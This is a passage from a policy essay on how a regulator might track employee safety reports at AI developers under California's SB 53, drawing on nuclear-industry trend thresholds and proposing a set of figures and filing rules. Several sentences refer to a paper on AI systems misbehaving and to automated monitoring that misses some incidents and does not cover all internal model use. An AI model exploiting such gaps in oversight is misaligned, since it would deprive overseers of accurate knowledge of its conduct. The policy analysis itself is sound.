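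With so few companies, they could also use a lower limit than the NRC's. If they asked questions whenever a developer had seven or more reports, they would raise a false alarm about once every six years and notice a doubled rate in 39% of years. That seems a reasonable trade-off if the first step is only a letter or a meeting. Staff could also read all 15 reports, and would notice ten similar complaints, like those at Saint Lucie, without a statistical rule.

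A year without reports is harder to interpret. A developer that expects three reports a year has a 5% chance of receiving none, and the chance that at least one of the five developers receives none is about 23%. The chance of two such years in a row at a particular company is only about 0.25%, but by then any problem could be two years old.

Three reports per company may also be far too high an estimate under SB 53, which excludes most minor concerns. If each developer averaged only one report every two years, a company whose rate tripled would still have no reports in 22% of years, and no choice of limit could reveal the increase in those years.

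### Differences between the industries

The NRC calculates its median from more than 50 sites. With five developers, the median is the third-highest count. If each averages three reports a year, the median will be three in only about 40% of years. In about 30% it will be two, which reduces the limit from nine to six, and in about 24% it will be four or more, which raises the limit to at least 12. A developer could cross the limit because its competitors received fewer reports than usual. If three of the five had no reports, the limit would be zero and a single report would flag a company.

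The number of regulated companies is unlikely to grow enough for a median to work well. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act, was drafted on the assumption that its rules would apply to about 5 to 15 developers. A fixed limit, or a comparison with each company's own past, would work better.

Comparisons with the past are also difficult because AI developers can grow quickly. If a developer doubles its staff and nothing else changes, its expected reports rise from three to six, and it has a 39% chance of receiving seven or more. The regulator can adjust for this by dividing reports by the number of covered employees, but LawAI's broad and narrow readings of that term would give very different rates. Three reports are 2 per thousand if 1,500 people are covered and 50 per thousand if 60 are, so a company could greatly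 change its rate by changing how its lawyers interpret the term.

Inspectors are already on site when a nuclear plant's count is high. The NRC's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R)* (2026) budgets between 110 and 134 hours a year at each site for reviewing trends and following up selected problems. Inspectors compare the problems they find with those the company has recorded. If a department has recorded very few, they consider whether its staff's threshold for reporting is too high. California has nobody who could make this comparison inside an AI developer, so an unusually low count would be hard to investigate even if someone noticed it.

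The nuclear industry also has measures, such as unplanned reactor shutdowns, that researchers can use to check whether reports and surveys reflect safety. AI developers have no agreed equivalent, and SB 53's list of critical safety incidents is too narrow to serve as one. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a paper on misbehaviour by AI systems, concludes that nearly every incident it discusses appears to fall outside the law's definition, though it leaves the question to a separate legal analysis. The paper recommends counting the cases that developers contained as well as the failures. That would produce more data, but a developer that looked harder would find more incidents and might seem less safe.

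There are too few AI developers for a study like the one of 63 nuclear sites, even with a perfect measure of safety. In that study, a correlation of about 0.25 was enough to be statistically significant. With five companies it would have to be about 0.88, and with 15 about 0.51. Researchers would need to follow the same developers for many years, and the companies and their technology would change in that time.

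AI agents create a problem that the nuclear industry has hardly had to face. At Company A in the earlier example, staff notice half of 100 problems and report 80% of those, which makes 40 reports. If agents took over half of the work and staff noticed only 10% of the problems in that half, they would notice 30 problems in total and report 24. Reports would fall by 40% even though employees were no more afraid to report and the work was no safer. A staff survey would not detect that employees were noticing fewer problems, because they could truthfully say that they report what they see.

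A developer could partly make up for this by counting the problems that its automated monitoring finds in agents' work. But monitoring also misses some problems. *Deviant Machines* notes that Anthropic's first scan missed one of four incidents and that its offline monitoring does not cover all internal use of its models. A developer could estimate how much it misses by planting harmless test problems and recording how many its staff and monitoring catch.

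### A possible set of figures

Several organisations have proposed that developers publish more than the number of reports they receive. AIWI wants them to publish the number of reports received and resolved, the outcomes, retaliation complaints, the share of anonymous reports, whistleblowers' satisfaction and survey evidence that staff know about and trust the system. The Future of Life Institute looks for similar measures, "not just volume", and in July 2025 it gave a zero on this item to nearly every developer it rated. The European Commission's code mentions anonymous surveys and active use of internal channels as signs of a healthy risk culture, but sets no target for either.

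The set of figures below draws on these proposals and the nuclear evidence. A regulator would need all the figures for each company, defined the same way every year.

| Figure | What it guards against | How a company could game it | What a marked change should prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal reports per 1,000 covered employees | Mistaking growth in staff for a change in behaviour | Encourage trivial reports, or redefine who is covered | Read a sample of reports, and ask staff why they use the channel more or less |
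| External reports per 1,000 covered employees | Relying only on the company's own records | Discourage staff from contacting the authorities | Confidential interviews in the teams concerned |
| Share substantiated | Treating every report as true, or dismissing them all | Reject valid internal concerns, or split one valid concern into several | Independent review of a sample of rejected reports |
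| Time to closure, and age of open reports | Managers who receive concerns but do not act | Close cases before fixing the problem | Check whether the company fixed the problems in its oldest and fastest cases |
| Retaliation claims, including settled and withdrawn ones | Punishment that frightens other staff | Settle early, or find another reason to dismiss someone | Trace what happened to people who reported |
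| Anonymous survey results and response rates | Silence, which leaves no report to count | Press staff for favourable answers | Interviews in departments with low scores or few responses |

Time to closure needs the second figure because an average of closed cases omits those still open, which can be the worst. Suppose a company closes nine reports in 20 days each and leaves the tenth open for two years. Its average for closed cases is still 20 days. The 1996 report about acid on the reactor lid at Davis-Besse was the kind of case such an average would omit.

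The share of concerns substantiated is most useful when someone outside the company decides which concerns are true. For internal reports, the developer judges its own conduct, so a low share could mean either that the concerns were unfounded or that the investigations were poor. Some cases, such as OpenAI's reviews of safety concerns, may also end without a finding, and developers would have to list these separately instead of counting them as unsubstantiated.

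A count of proven retaliation would miss most disputes. The NRC says about half of the discrimination cases that go to mediation have historically settled, which leaves no finding. AIWI suggests recording how many whistleblowers later leave the company, which would catch some cases that formal claims miss. People change jobs for many reasons, so the regulator should compare whistleblowers' departure rate with that of colleagues in similar roles who did not report anything.

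The figures are more useful together than separately. If internal reports fall, external reports rise and staff report more fear in the survey, the regulator has a strong case for interviewing staff. If internal reports rise while closure times stay short and survey results improve, the most likely explanation is that people trust the channel more. But if internal reports fall and survey results do not change, the regulator should also ask whether AI agents have taken over work that staff used to check.

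Adding the figures into a single score, as England's hospital regulator did, would be a mistake. Griffiths and colleagues found that the regulator's highest-risk group included only 6 of the 13 trusts that inspectors later rated "Inadequate". Using that group to predict the inadequate trusts was right for 72.8% of inspections, while predicting that no trust was inadequate would have been right for 87%.

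The regulator should also decide in advance how it will respond to each change, because people can find a favourable explanation for almost any number. A health minister welcomed the 2024/25 rise in cases brought to England's Freedom to Speak Up guardians. From April to September 2025 the guardians received 18,113 cases, almost the same as the 18,163 a year earlier. According to Patient Safety Learning, a British charity, the steady number suggests workers are still willing to speak up. Both readings may be correct, but a regulator that welcomes both rises and steady figures has no threshold for concern.

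### Confidential or public filing

If developers had to publish these figures under their own names, researchers could check the regulator's conclusions, and employees could compare companies before joining one. The regulator would also find it harder to ignore a bad result. Such openness is not unusual in other industries. AIWI cites a 2024 study of about 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases.

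Publication would also give managers a stronger reason to keep the numbers low, especially before a stock market listing. It could expose people too, because if a developer with a small safety team published that it had received one report about biological weapons, colleagues might easily guess who made it. The NRC withholds figures for most small users of radioactive material for this reason.

In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google DeepMind, proposed a compromise for sharing technical information about dangerous models. Developers would give the government full details under their own names. Competitors and independent experts would receive a more limited version, with developers' names removed where the information could damage a company's reputation. Only developers that contributed information would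 receive any from the others. Staff concerns could be shared the same way, though removing company names offers little protection when there are only five companies and one of them has just been in the news.

Kolt and colleagues also discuss objections that companies are likely to raise. Reports could harm a developer's reputation, reveal commercial secrets or be used against it in court, and competitors might disclose less. A duty to disclose test results could also discourage companies from testing thoroughly. That last objection applies to surveys too, because a company that must hand over the results has a reason to ask only easy questions. A regulator could avoid this by writing the core questions itself.

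To reduce the legal risk, Kolt and colleagues suggest a *safe harbour* that would protect companies from liability arising from their participation. For staff concerns, it would have to be narrow. It should protect a developer from being penalised merely for reporting a high number of concerns, but not from penalties for retaliating against an employee or ignoring a danger. Kolt and colleagues also recommend penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting, and independent auditors to help detect it. Without audits, the company that reports most honestly could easily have the worst figures.

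Trade secrets are a weaker reason to withhold counts of employee concerns than to withhold technical reports. The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies had lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that the laws could expose trade secrets, although Anthropic supported SB 53. The number of concerns and the time taken to close them reveal almost nothing about how a model works. A detailed breakdown by subject might reveal an unannounced project, so the regulator could keep that part confidential.

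A more serious difficulty is that the government may be unable to make good use of confidential filings. Kolt and colleagues list weak institutional capacity among the main obstacles to their plan. The experts who led drafting of the European code wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people and asked for a dedicated channel for whistleblowers. If a regulator lacks the staff to question a developer's figures, keeping them secret mainly protects the company, because nobody else can question them either.

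The best arrangement probably differs by figure. Survey results from hundreds of people and typical closure times identify nobody, so developers could publish them under their own names. External reports and retaliation claims are few enough to expose individuals, so companies and the Attorney General could share them in confidence and publish only multi-year totals. The regulator could also publish how many developers it had questioned because of the figures and how many of those inquiries found a problem, so that after a few years outsiders would at least know whether the system was finding problems.

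California would need a new law to require most of this, and it would need officials with the authority to interview a developer's employees. Without that authority, a developer could refuse to let anyone speak to its safety team, and the regulator would have no way to find out why the six numbers had changed.
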